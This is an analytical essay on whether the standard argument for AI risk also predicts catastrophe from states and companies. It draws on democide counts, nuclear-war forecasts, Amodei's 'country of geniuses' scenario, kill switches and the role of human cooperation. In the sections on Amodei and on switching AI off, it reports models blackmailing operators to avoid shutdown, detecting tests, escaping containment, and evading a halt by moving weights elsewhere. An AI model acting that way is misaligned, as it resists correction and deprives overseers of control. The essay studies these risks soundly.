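The best-known total comes from the political scientist R. J. Rummel, who defined democide in *Democide in Totalitarian States* as "the murder of any person or people by a government". The term excludes soldiers who die in battle but includes people who die because a government is recklessly indifferent to their lives, for example in a labour camp. Rummel collected published estimates for each government, which often differed widely, and worked out a low, a middle and a high figure. His middle figures add up to 174 million deaths for the twentieth century.

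He later raised this by half. He had counted none of the deaths in the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1962 as murder, but now counted 38 million. In a note that Marginal Revolution's *Democide* (2005) reproduced, he attributed the change in his total to Jung Chang's family memoir *Wild Swans* and the biography of Mao that she wrote with Jon Halliday. *20th Century Democide*, his revised tally, also adds 50 million deaths under colonial rule, for which he had previously counted 870,000. The new total is 262 million, and these two revisions account for a third of it. Historians had known about the famine for years, so the first revision mainly reflects a new judgement about whether Mao's government was guilty of it.

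The underlying data are also in dispute. *Tito's Slaughterhouse* (Dulić 2004) examined Rummel's figures for communist Yugoslavia, which put the dead at just over a million. Dulić found that many of the estimates Rummel used came from hearsay and highly biased authors, and that they affected the middle figures in his statistics. Rummel objected, and Dulić replied in *A Reply to Rummel* (2004) that Rummel had avoided the central question of whether his sources were reliable. Dulić added that the problem might extend beyond Yugoslavia, because Rummel used the same method everywhere.

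Barbara Harff, a political scientist who studies genocide, has also questioned Rummel's data, and contrasts his broad category, democide, with the narrower one of genocide. The choice of category matters because a famine that a government caused and ignored can count as democide without being an attempt to destroy a people.

The comparison with AI depends more on the rough scale of the killing than on the exact total. Even if Rummel's original figure were twice the true number, governments would still have murdered 87 million people in a hundred years. But the world's population grew from about 1.6 billion to about 6 billion over the same century. The record of mass killing is therefore strong evidence that powerful organisations can do terrible harm, but much weaker evidence that they tend to kill everyone.

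### Nuclear arsenals and the odds of using them

Nuclear weapons bring states closer to the outcome described in the standard case for AI risk. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that nine states had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles kept on high alert. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. The worldwide total has fallen since the Cold War, but SIPRI expects it to start rising again.

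The list of nuclear-armed states is fair evidence for instrumental convergence. The United States, China, India, Israel and North Korea want very different things, but all decided that nuclear weapons would make them safer. However, about 180 other states have done without them, many under an ally's protection, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. So states with different goals tend to want security, but they don't all seek it by getting the most powerful weapon available.

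The chance of nuclear war is hard to estimate because there are so few past cases. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median specialist gave a probability of 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, while a sample of the American public gave 10%. The participants took the task seriously, spending a median of nine hours on two surveys, but few of them came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where several of the most likely wars would start.

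A 5% chance over about 21 years is roughly one in 400 each year. If that annual risk stayed constant, the total over a century would be more than one in five. For the superforecasters' figure, it would be about one in 20. Bunn (2026) makes the same point in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* about a chance of only one in a thousand each year, which adds up to nearly 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years.

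Earlier surveys give some reason for caution about all these numbers. Williams and colleagues recount that 79 security specialists in the 2005 Lugar Survey gave a median estimate of 20% for the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. No attack occurred, but their estimate implied an 80% chance of that outcome, so the result is little evidence of whether they were right.

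Participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament estimated the risk of larger disasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, nuclear specialists put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 8%, and superforecasters put it at 4%. The specialists put the chance of human extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.55%. Only twelve nuclear specialists took part, and forecasters were unsure which past events to base their estimates on.

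Anderson (2026) reports in *Is The World Ending?* that AI specialists in the same tournament gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and that superforecasters gave 0.4%. A commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* relied on these figures in October 2026 when it called the risk of extinction this century "non-zero". The tournament ended shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so its estimates are old for such a fast-moving field. Anderson contrasts them with the estimate of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic and puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

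These estimates are a problem for anyone who answers Grace by pointing to governments. They justify serious worry about states, but the standard argument for AI risk, applied to states, implies that disaster is *very likely*. Almost nobody who studies nuclear war thinks that, so the argument still proves too much.

Nuclear war is also a different kind of failure from the one in the standard case. Bunn thinks a rational decision to start one is hard to imagine, and that the greater danger comes from accidents, false information, unauthorised launches and leaders who misjudge each other in a crisis. A paperclip-making AI, by contrast, would be deliberately pursuing its goal. An accident involving several AI systems with competing owners is a better parallel to nuclear risk.

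### What survival is evidence for

The claim that companies and states will probably not ruin the future rests largely on the fact that they haven't yet. Although states have existed for about five thousand years, none could have killed everyone before 1945, so the relevant record is about 81 years of behavior by the few states that have had the means.

Eighty-one years without a nuclear war is limited evidence about how high the yearly risk has been. If the risk had been 1% a year, the chance of no nuclear war in that time would have been 44%. If it had been 0.1%, the chance would have been 92%. The absence of war therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one. Even a yearly risk of 3.6% would have left a one in twenty chance of no war.

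Near misses might help to fill the gap. President Kennedy reportedly guessed that the Cuban missile crisis had a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. According to Bunn, American agencies estimated in 2022 that there was a 50% chance Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) quotes the *Lancet* commission's count of 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. If each close call had a 10% chance of becoming a war, the chance of escaping all 21 was about 11%, so the world was lucky. At 3% each, the chance of escaping them all was about 53%. Nobody knows which figure is nearer the truth, because the same incident can look like a narrow escape or like a safety system that worked.

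Survivorship bias makes the historical record even harder to interpret. If a state had killed everyone, no historians would be left to record it, so any historian will find that humanity has survived so far. Suppose there are a hundred planets. On fifty, powerful organisations are harmless, and on the other fifty they have a 90% chance of killing everyone within a given period. At the end of that period, about 55 planets still have historians, who all find that no organisation has killed everyone. Fifty of those planets are harmless, so a historian who reasons as a random member of the surviving group should conclude that their own planet is probably harmless too. Others reply that we have only one planet, and that its historians were bound to find that humanity had survived, whether the planet was harmless or lucky. Philosophers have not settled which way of reasoning is right.

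The problem mostly concerns events that would leave no witnesses. A nuclear war that killed ten million people, or even half of humanity, would leave billions to remember it. The absence of such wars since 1945 is therefore real evidence, though 81 years provide little of it. The same applies to conventional war. The Second World War killed about 3% of the people then alive, and no war since has come close to that share.

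The bias hides a great deal of destruction that falls short of human extinction. In the 1750s the Qing dynasty set out to destroy the Dzungars, a people of Central Asia, and within a few years war and smallpox had killed most of them. People who say that we have lived with powerful states for thousands of years are describing only the experience of the survivors.

The Dzungars were a match for the Qing until internal feuds broke them up, and their fate suggests another reason to hesitate before applying the record to AI, which is that states have nearly always had rivals. A government that wanted to rule the world has always had to deal with others of similar strength, so its failure to do so is weak evidence of what it would have done without them. The closest exception is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons and did not use them to impose its rule.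 This is mildly reassuring, but it is a single case. The United States had only a handful of bombs in 1946, its people were tired of war, and the Soviet army was still strong enough to threaten Western Europe.

Inside their borders, however, governments have often faced no rival, and most of the killing Rummel counted happened there, to people who could not defend themselves. He concluded that governments kill more when their power has fewer limits. His figures are disputed, so the strength of the pattern is uncertain, but the famine under Mao and the murders under Stalin and Hitler fit it well. If the pattern holds, the peaceful part of the record depends on a balance of power between states and is a poor guide to how an AI without equals would behave.

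### The case with the missing premises added

The standard case needs several changes if it is to predict disaster from AI without also predicting it from companies and governments. One version is:

1. People will build AI systems that reliably achieve difficult goals, and some of those goals will conflict badly with what humans want.
2. Together, those systems will become more capable than humanity with all its tools and organisations.
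3. They will be able to act without the help of people who might refuse.
4. They will pursue their goals consistently enough to use this advantage against people.
5. No rival of similar power, human or artificial, will stop them in time.
6. So the future will probably be bad.

Requiring AI to surpass *humanity* excludes companies, which are not smart enough, but it also sets a much higher bar for AI. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean because he lives among the accumulated discoveries of millions of other people. An AI somewhat smarter than the best human would be like a cleverer Bob, and would still have to buy most of what it needed from others. The revised argument therefore applies to very large numbers of AI systems, or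 to systems much further ahead of humans, but not to one slightly superhuman system. Grace does expect AI to be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating.

The premise about acting without people turns one of her suggestions, that companies are made of humans, into a claim about AI. Officials and soldiers would have reasons to resist a plan that killed them and their families, which helps explain why no state has tried to kill everyone. It explains much less about how states killed so many outsiders and minorities, since plenty of people went along with that. The premise isn't true of AI yet, because people still build the chips and keep the power stations running. With this premise included, the argument implies serious danger only once machines can do that work, or once AI systems can reliably get people to do it by paying, persuading or deceiving them.

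Consistency is harder to assess. Instrumental convergence applies most strongly to a system that always does whatever best serves a fixed goal. Grace doubts that useful AI has to be like this. An AI might behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, who plans and forecasts as a good manager would but never considers taking over the world to do it. She adds that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways, so the market may favour rule-following AI. Jenner and Treutlein reply that the difficulty of the task matters more than the design. If all of humanity has failed to achieve something, any system that reliably achieves it must find new methods, and many of those will involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. This is a good reason to worry about the most ambitious uses of AI, but not much of one to worry about uses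 such as running a warehouse.

The premise about rivals distinguishes AI from states more than the other premises do. If several AI systems of similar strength, or people equipped with such systems, restrain each other, the future might resemble the nuclear age, with a modest but persistent annual risk. If one system gets far ahead, or if many copies act as a single side, the balance that has restrained states will be missing.

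These additions better explain how disaster could happen, but they make it less certain that it will. If, purely for illustration, each of the five premises has a 70% chance of being true given that the ones before it are, the chance that all five are true is about 17%. The actual chance of disaster could be higher, because AI capable enough to surpass humanity would probably also find it easier to do without human help, and because disaster could happen in some other way. It could also be much lower if any one premise is doubtful. Grace similarly did not see, despite her concern, how anyone could conclude that disaster was overwhelmingly likely.

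## Advanced AI imagined as a foreign country

An AI system somewhat smarter than the best human still could not match humanity as a whole, but millions of them working together might. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines them as the people of a new country. In this scenario, 50 million people appear somewhere in the world in about 2027, each much more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist, and each thinking ten times as fast as we do. The reader plays the national security adviser of a major state, who has to tell the government how worried to be.

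The country stands for a kind of AI that Amodei had earlier called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Each genius is a copy of a model that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields, can do anything a person can do at a computer, and can work alone for weeks. The hardware used to train the model can run millions of copies, which can work separately or together.

### What the adviser would ask

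Amodei's adviser first asks whether the country is hostile or shares our values, and whether it could dominate the world through better weapons, cyberattacks, propaganda or factories. A country that simply followed instructions would also be dangerous, because terrorists could use its people as mercenaries, and a dictator or company that controlled it could use it to seize power. Even if it only traded peacefully, it might put huge numbers of people out of work and concentrate wealth in a few hands. Its inventions might also change the world so fast that other societies became unstable.

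Amodei thinks a competent adviser would probably call this the most serious threat to national security in a century or more. His argument has roughly this form:

1. If the country chose to take over the world, it would have a fairly good chance of succeeding.
2. Nobody can be confident that it won't choose to.
3. Even if it never does, other people could use it to do great harm, and its peaceful activities could be very disruptive.
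4. A government should treat a possible disaster of this size as a grave threat before it knows whether the disaster will happen.
5. So the country is a grave threat even while its intentions are unknown.

The second premise needs the most support. Amodei disagrees with people who think AI models will be safe because companies train them to do what people ask, since models have already deceived, cheated and blackmailed in tests. He also rejects the opposite view, that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power, because he thinks the argument for it is plausible but unproven. Models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from human writing, so they needn't pursue a single goal at any cost. But some of their odd behaviour will persist, and some of that will be harmful. A model might decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, or that it is in a video game which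 it wins by eliminating the other players. Neither scenario depends on instrumental convergence, so doubts about that idea don't remove Amodei's worry.

### How much thinking the country could do

Multiplying the country's population by its thinking speed relative to humans gives the person-years of thinking it does in a year. Fifty million people who think ten times as fast as we do complete 500 million person-years of thinking per calendar year, more than the population of the United States does. Software also doesn't need to sleep. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so 500 million years of uninterrupted thought equal a year's work for about 2.2 billion full-time employees, compared with about 3.7 billion workers worldwide.

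The result depends heavily on the assumptions, and Amodei's figures vary. He defines powerful AI as running at 10 to 100 times human speed, but in describing the adviser's problem he uses both "hundreds of times" and ten times. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human speed, using 6% of its computing power.

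| Assumption | Copies | Speed compared with a person | Person-years of thought per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million copies, at Amodei's lowest speed | 1 million | 10 | 10 million |
| AI 2027 | 1 million | 50 | 50 million |
| Amodei's country with no advantage in speed | 50 million | 1 | 50 million |
| Amodei's country as the adviser meets it | 50 million | 10 | 500 million |
| The top of the range in his definition | 50 million | 100 | 5 billion |
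| "Hundreds of times", taken as 300 | 50 million | 300 | 15 billion |

A million minds at 50 times human speed and 50 million at normal speed do the same amount of thinking, but the larger group, like a large company, can't speed up a single train of thought. Faster thinking also doesn't speed up physical processes. If a drug trial takes three years, a population that thinks ten times as fast as we do waits for what feels like thirty. Amodei acknowledges that such physical delays may hold the country back.

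Whether anyone could run 50 million copies depends partly on the supply of chips. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much text one recent generation of Nvidia chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could produce with Kimi K2.6, a large open model. It counts text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assumes that each user gets at least 35 a second. Dividing its totals for late 2025 by 35 gives about 14 million copies running at once if each has to handle a book's worth of text at a time, and about 570 million if each handles only short requests. Epoch AI finds that capacity is growing 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, even the lower figure would reach 50 million around the end of 2026.

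The population is therefore realistic, but the speed is more doubtful. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, puts human thought at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 8 tokens a second. A copy producing 35 tokens a second is about four times as fast, provided that each of its tokens accomplishes as much as one of ours. In one set of software tasks, though, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on work that takes a person an hour. At 35 tokens a second, that would take between about 50 minutes and eight hours. Operators can run each copy faster, but the same chips can usually run fewer copies at that speed.

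No single company controls all these chips, either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing power at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. Allowing for the uncertain value of a token, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks that AI could already do, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. A rougher calculation on a personal website, 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), finds only 6.8 million for the whole world. It defines a worker as a system that produces about 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week, a much more demanding standard. Fifty million copies is thus a reasonable number for the world's hardware in 2026 but a high one for a single company. These estimates don't assume that every copy is a genius, and a model that met Amodei's definition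 might need more hardware per copy.

### Territory, an army and a record

Others usually have to fight to enter a country's territory, but AI systems run in buildings that belong to someone else. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. These companies control the geniuses' electricity and answer to an existing state, so an adviser in Washington would find much of the new country in the United States and subject to American law. An adviser in Beijing would see it as an American asset, and the American government's intentions might matter more than those of the geniuses.

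The country has no army, which Amodei considers the best objection to his claim that it could take over the world. He replies that it could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or build its own robots. He also doubts that it would need bodies, because people already do a lot for others they have never met. They do, but they can also refuse, so his argument is stronger for robots than for human helpers.

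An adviser normally judges a country's intentions by its past behaviour, and a country that appeared last week has none. AI is easier to assess in one way, because developers can put a model in the same situation thousands of times and count how often it misbehaves, which nobody could do with the Soviet Union. But Amodei reports that one of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could detect when it was being tested. When researchers altered a model's internal workings to make it believe that it was not being tested, it behaved worse. Companies also replace their models often, and good conduct by one model is limited evidence about the next.

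Copies that write software for thousands of different customers are no more a collective agent than pedestrians on a street, though calling them a country suggests that they act together. They could become one if they came to share a goal, and researchers have begun to run experiments on how AI agents in groups influence each other. Part of Amodei's concern is that AI systems could all go wrong in the same way, because companies use similar training methods and many systems may derive from a few models. For the same reason, he doubts that well-behaved systems would reliably keep the others in check.

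### Switching the country off

Unlike a government facing a rival country, the people who run the hardware can stop the AI systems from thinking. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company has built a central system that tracks the models running in its research and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains that each time a job asks to run the model, the machines check whether it still has permission, and refuse if Control Room has marked it for stopping. Stopping a job takes time because the machines store recent permissions for a short period. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, they refuse every request until it works again. The system covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models, and the company has separate ways to shut down its public services.

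This is far more power than any state has over a foreign country, but it is new. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown at OpenAI failed in September 2026 and that a person ended the run about two and a half hours later. Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) reports the same delay and notes that American lawmakers were pushing for AI kill switches.

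To a population that thinks ten times as fast as we do, 35 seconds would feel like about six minutes, and two and a half hours like a day. At a hundred times our speed, the 35 seconds would feel like an hour and the two and a half hours like ten days. The 35 seconds begin only once someone decides to intervene, so the speed of the switch makes little difference if a system hides what it is doing for a month.

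The switch would stop being decisive if the "country" moved to someone else's computers, because Control Room has no power over a copy of the model's weights there. Stopping a system also doesn't undo what it has already done. If an AI system added a hidden flaw to software that thousands of hospitals install, the flaw would remain after the system was stopped, and the hospitals would still have to find it.

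People may also be unwilling to use the switch. Germany got more than half of its gas from Russia in 2021, and it kept buying Russian gas after the invasion of Ukraine because its factories and homes depended on it. A country whose banks, hospitals and power grid relied on AI would face a similar choice. The switch also doesn't protect against the people who control it, and an adviser to a foreign government can't use it.

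An owner's ability to halt an AI system is decisive as long as the system runs only on machines the owner controls, the owner can see what it is doing, and everyone else can manage without it for a while. The owner could lose control of the machines in an afternoon, while society is more likely to come to depend on AI over years, through thousands of sensible decisions to buy it.

### Capability without hostility

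Being able to do harm is different from wanting to. France could destroy most of Britain's cities with its nuclear missiles, yet British governments don't treat France as an enemy. A British adviser who ranked threats by capability alone would put some of Britain's closest allies near the top. Caplan similarly complains that "not automatically nice" is a weak reason to worry.

Amodei can reply that Britain has good reasons to trust France, including a long alliance and an elected government whose debates anyone can follow, but has no comparable reasons to trust a country that has just appeared. Four of the adviser's five worries don't require the country to be hostile. If the possible harm is large enough, even a small chance of hostility matters. For illustration, a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people has an expected toll of 80 million deaths, about as many as in the Second World War.

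This is a good defence of taking the country seriously, but it makes the threat's ranking depend on its probability. If that were one in 100,000, the expected death toll from a takeover would be 80,000, far fewer than die on the world's roads each year. Amodei denies that disaster is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, and in this argument he claims only that it has a "measurable probability". The thought experiment shows how much would be at stake, but the probability has to come from evidence about how AI systems behave.

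### Precautions that alarm other states

If AI is a foreign country, the obvious responses are to arm, form alliances and stay ahead, but these can make a government less safe. In a *security dilemma*, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950, one state arms to protect itself. Its neighbour can't be sure the weapons are only for defence, so it arms too, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. They may end up at war even though both wanted only to be safe. Robert Jervis, another political scientist, later argued that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell whether a state is preparing to attack or to defend itself. AI fits the second condition well because a model that finds flaws in software can help people repair or exploit them.

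Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that Amodei's essay never discusses this problem. Amodei wants democracies to form an "entente" that develops powerful AI before autocracies do, and he considers it important for Anthropic to supply American defence and intelligence agencies. The article compares this with the rival alliances that turned a local crisis into the First World War. It adds that a government can be autocratic at home without threatening anyone abroad, so the adviser should ask whether a country is *aggressive*, and it considers the United States much more aggressive than China. Even if one rejects that verdict, the difficulty remains, because an adviser in Beijing who applied Amodei's reasoning to American data centres would advise that China faces its gravest threat in a century and must catch up.

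The best reply is that a clear lead may be safer than a close race, because a country that is well ahead has time to spend a few months on safety. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, Amodei said that worrying about a race and supporting export controls on chips "aren't really opposed", because the case that worried him was two equally matched countries. But a clear lead is safer only if the country behind accepts its position. If it expects the leader to dominate it permanently, it has a reason to steal the model's weights or attack the data centres while it still can.

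Amodei's company has since moved towards its critics on this point. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, in June 2026 Anthropic urged its rivals and partners to help build a multilateral system of AI arms control, a common remedy for a security dilemma. That week, Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, described two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, and saw little sign of an arms control agreement.

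A similar dilemma could arise between people and the AI system itself. Amodei describes a laboratory experiment in which Claude, told that it was going to be shut down, sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch. Models from other major companies often did the same. People install a switch as a precaution, but it is an obstacle to a system with its own goals and gives that system a reason to hide or act first. Developers can try to train a model that doesn't resist shutdown, whereas a state can't choose what its neighbour wants. But good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of success if the model could tell when it was being tested.

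## States are made of people

Amodei's imagined country has no people in it, unlike every real country. Hobbes described people as both the material and the makers of the state, and Grace suggested that companies may be less dangerous than AI because they are made of humans. This *human composition* can restrain a state in three ways. A state needs *cooperation*, because it can't collect taxes or fight a war unless enough people agree to do the work. Its members have *shared needs*, so no government wants a world without air or food. Its members also have *familiar motives*, because outsiders know from their own lives what fear, pride and ambition do to people.

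An actor can lack one of these limits and still have the others. A dictator with a robot army would need very little cooperation but would still need air to breathe. An AI system that hired people to run its power stations wouldn't need food, but it would need those people's cooperation.

### A tyrant with two hands

Étienne de La Boétie, a young Frenchman, set out the argument about cooperation around 1550 in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (English translation, 1942). He pointed out that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands. The other eyes that spy for him and hands that strike for him belong to his subjects. If they stop helping him, he will fall like a giant statue that has lost its base, so they don't need to attack him. According to Liberty Fund's *No. 25*, an introduction to the essay, the work was too radical to publish in La Boétie's lifetime, and copies circulated privately.

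La Boétie also explained why people rarely stop helping a tyrant. About six people profit from being close to him, six hundred profit from the six, and six thousand from the six hundred, until a large part of the country has something to lose. Refusing alone is also dangerous. A clerk who resigns loses a salary and is replaced.

In *On Violence* (1970), the political philosopher Hannah Arendt distinguished *power* from *violence*. Power, in her sense, is people's ability to act together, and it lasts only as long as the group does. Violence depends on tools, such as guns, that multiply the strength of whoever holds them. Soldiers can destroy a movement's power by clearing a square, but if they stop obeying, the government has nobody to fire its weapons. Arendt thought that no government had ever relied on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. She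 named robot soldiers as one invention that could change this, because they might let one person destroy anyone at the push of a button.

On Arendt's definitions, a large group of AI copies working together would have something like power of its own, but it would contain no people who might leave. A person who commanded such copies would have an army's capacity for violence without having to keep the support of soldiers.

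### How often mass refusal succeeds

The political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth tested La Boétie's idea in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), using 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Most of these campaigns tried to overthrow a regime, end a foreign occupation or break away from a state. Stephan and Chenoweth classed a campaign as nonviolent if it relied mainly on methods such as strikes, boycotts and protests. They counted it as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had clearly contributed to the result. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, and violent ones 26%.

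Among campaigns that a government met with violence, those that saw large-scale defections by the security forces were more than four times as likely to succeed. This fits Arendt's account, but soldiers also tend to desert a ruler who is already losing, so a campaign's progress may have caused some of the defections. Stephan and Chenoweth had expected nonviolent methods to make defections more likely, but found no significant effect. They also warned that their list probably overrepresents successes, because campaigns that the police crush early rarely enter the historical record.

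Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 628 campaigns up to 2019, of which 565 had ended:

| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Full success, 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success, 1900–2019 | 16% | 12% |
| Failure, 1900–2019 | 33% | 61% |
| Full success since 2010 | Under 34% | 8% |

Nonviolent campaigns did best in the 1990s, when 65% succeeded. But since 2010, governments have defeated about 90% of movements that demand democracy, according to the *Nonviolent Action Lab*, which Chenoweth directs at Harvard's Ash Center.

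In 2020 Chenoweth mainly blamed changes in the movements. Average participation at a campaign's peak had fallen from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3%, and organisers relied too heavily on demonstrations, which disrupt a government less than strikes do. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) gives more weight to the security forces, which now change sides less often. In 2000, police in Belgrade ignored an order to fire on a crowd demanding Slobodan Milošević's resignation, and some later said they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin. Governments have learned from such cases. They train their forces to suppress such sympathies, dismiss officers whose loyalty they doubt, and bring in outsiders, as Bahrain did with Saudi troops. Foreign soldiers are less likely to have relatives in the crowd, and drones have no personal ties to protesters.

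So the need for cooperation limits rulers less than La Boétie hoped, and this limit was weakening before armies had many robots. But these figures cover only governments that people openly tried to remove. They leave out rulers who drop a plan because the army might not carry it out, and nobody knows how often this happens.

### An officer who doubted and a battalion that obeyed

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm, because he thought the Americans were unlikely to start a war with only five missiles and he distrusted the new system. He was right; the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile launches.

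Petrov refused to pass on a warning that the computer rated as highly reliable, and he later said that colleagues with a purely military training would have passed it on. Nobody had ordered him to fire anything, and his superiors might not have launched on his word. A well-designed machine could also have noticed that an attack with only five missiles made no sense, but Petrov had a strong personal reason to be sure, because he lived in the country that a mistaken war would have destroyed.

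Reserve Police Battalion 101 is a hard case for any argument that relies on people refusing to carry out atrocities. Its roughly 500 men came from the Hamburg area. Most were middle-aged, and few were committed Nazis. On 13 July 1942, at Józefów in Poland, their commander told them they had to shoot the town's Jewish women, children and old people. He offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it, and about a dozen stepped forward. The battalion killed about 1,500 people that day. The historian Christopher Browning, who studied the men's later testimony in *Ordinary Men* (1992), estimated that only 10% to 20% of those assigned to the shooting got out of it. The battalion went on to shoot at least 38,000 Jews and put another 45,000 on trains to the Treblinka death camp.

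Browning thought many of the men took part because opting out meant looking weak and leaving the killing to their comrades. Daniel Goldhagen, who used the same records, put much more weight on hatred of Jews. On either explanation, the men's humanity did almost nothing to protect their victims. Many of the men were distressed, but their superiors responded by asking less of each of them, giving much of the later shooting to auxiliaries from Soviet territory and sending more victims to the camps.

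Petrov's own country was at risk, while the battalion's members had been taught by their government to see their victims as enemies. People are much more likely to refuse when the harm would fall on people like themselves. The fact that states are made of people therefore protects a state's own majority far more than it protects minorities or foreigners.

Wiener warned about organisations that treat people as cogs, and added that anything used as part of a machine is in fact part of the machine. A man who shoots whomever he is told to shoot restrains the state no more than his rifle does. An organisation made entirely of humans can therefore lack most of the benefit of being made of humans if it leaves them no room to use their own judgment or punishes them for using it.

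### Air, food and a way to save face

Because the people who run and support a state have basic human needs, there is a limit to the harm it can do, even if nobody is brave enough to resist. Even the worst governments have wanted crops to grow somewhere, because their own supporters had to eat. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that past systems could do terrible things but eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. It similarly argues that an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, as the Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, almost have. If AI systems could hold and spread ideas, a belief that was fatal to humans could outlast its human followers.

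Computers don't need air. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed data centre filled with nitrogen off Orkney, and two years later it reported that the servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of similar ones on land. Its engineers suspected that this was partly because there was no oxygen to corrode the metal. AI does need electricity, cooling and land, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that it could outbid people for them. As long as it also needs human workers, it has a reason to keep them alive, though not to treat them well.

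Leaders' need for the same air and food as everyone else does little to prevent slow or distant harm. Executives sold leaded petrol for half a century even though they breathed the lead too. In the Soviet famine of 1932 and 1933, officials in Moscow had enough to eat while millions of Ukrainian and Kazakh peasants starved. Shared needs do fairly reliably rule out a deliberate plan to make the world uninhabitable for everyone, the outcome that people who worry about AI fear most.

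Familiar motives make bargaining possible. During the Cuban missile crisis, Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, advised President Kennedy that Khrushchev would withdraw the missiles if he could tell his people that he had saved Cuba from invasion. Kennedy promised not to invade and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, and Khrushchev withdrew the missiles from Cuba. Thompson could work out what Khrushchev needed because both men understood what it is like to back down in public.

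Such guesses often go wrong even between humans. In 1982 Argentina's rulers seized the Falkland Islands because they didn't expect Britain to fight for them. A government's aims can also differ from those of every person in it, as with the rocket board. Still, a diplomat can usually ask, "What would I want in their place?" and get a useful answer. That question may not help with an AI system that has no body, no children and no fear of embarrassment, unless the system picked up humanlike motives in training.

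These limits do not constrain AI as they constrain states. Advanced AI already does not need air or food. It still depends on people's cooperation, but will need it less as robots improve. Whether its motives are familiar depends on how developers train it.

### When rulers need fewer people

AI could also change states themselves. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they can't run without them. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

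1. Large social systems now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need their work.
3. As AI does more of the work, the systems need people less, and people have less money and influence with which to steer them.
4. Some systems already reward harmful behaviour, and AI will be better at earning those rewards.
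5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, as when rich companies use their money to weaken the laws that restrain them.
6. People could therefore lose nearly all influence over their future, and eventually even the means to stay alive.

This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Businesses would adopt AI because their competitors did, and governments would adopt it because rival states did. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Most people have money to spend because employers need their labour.

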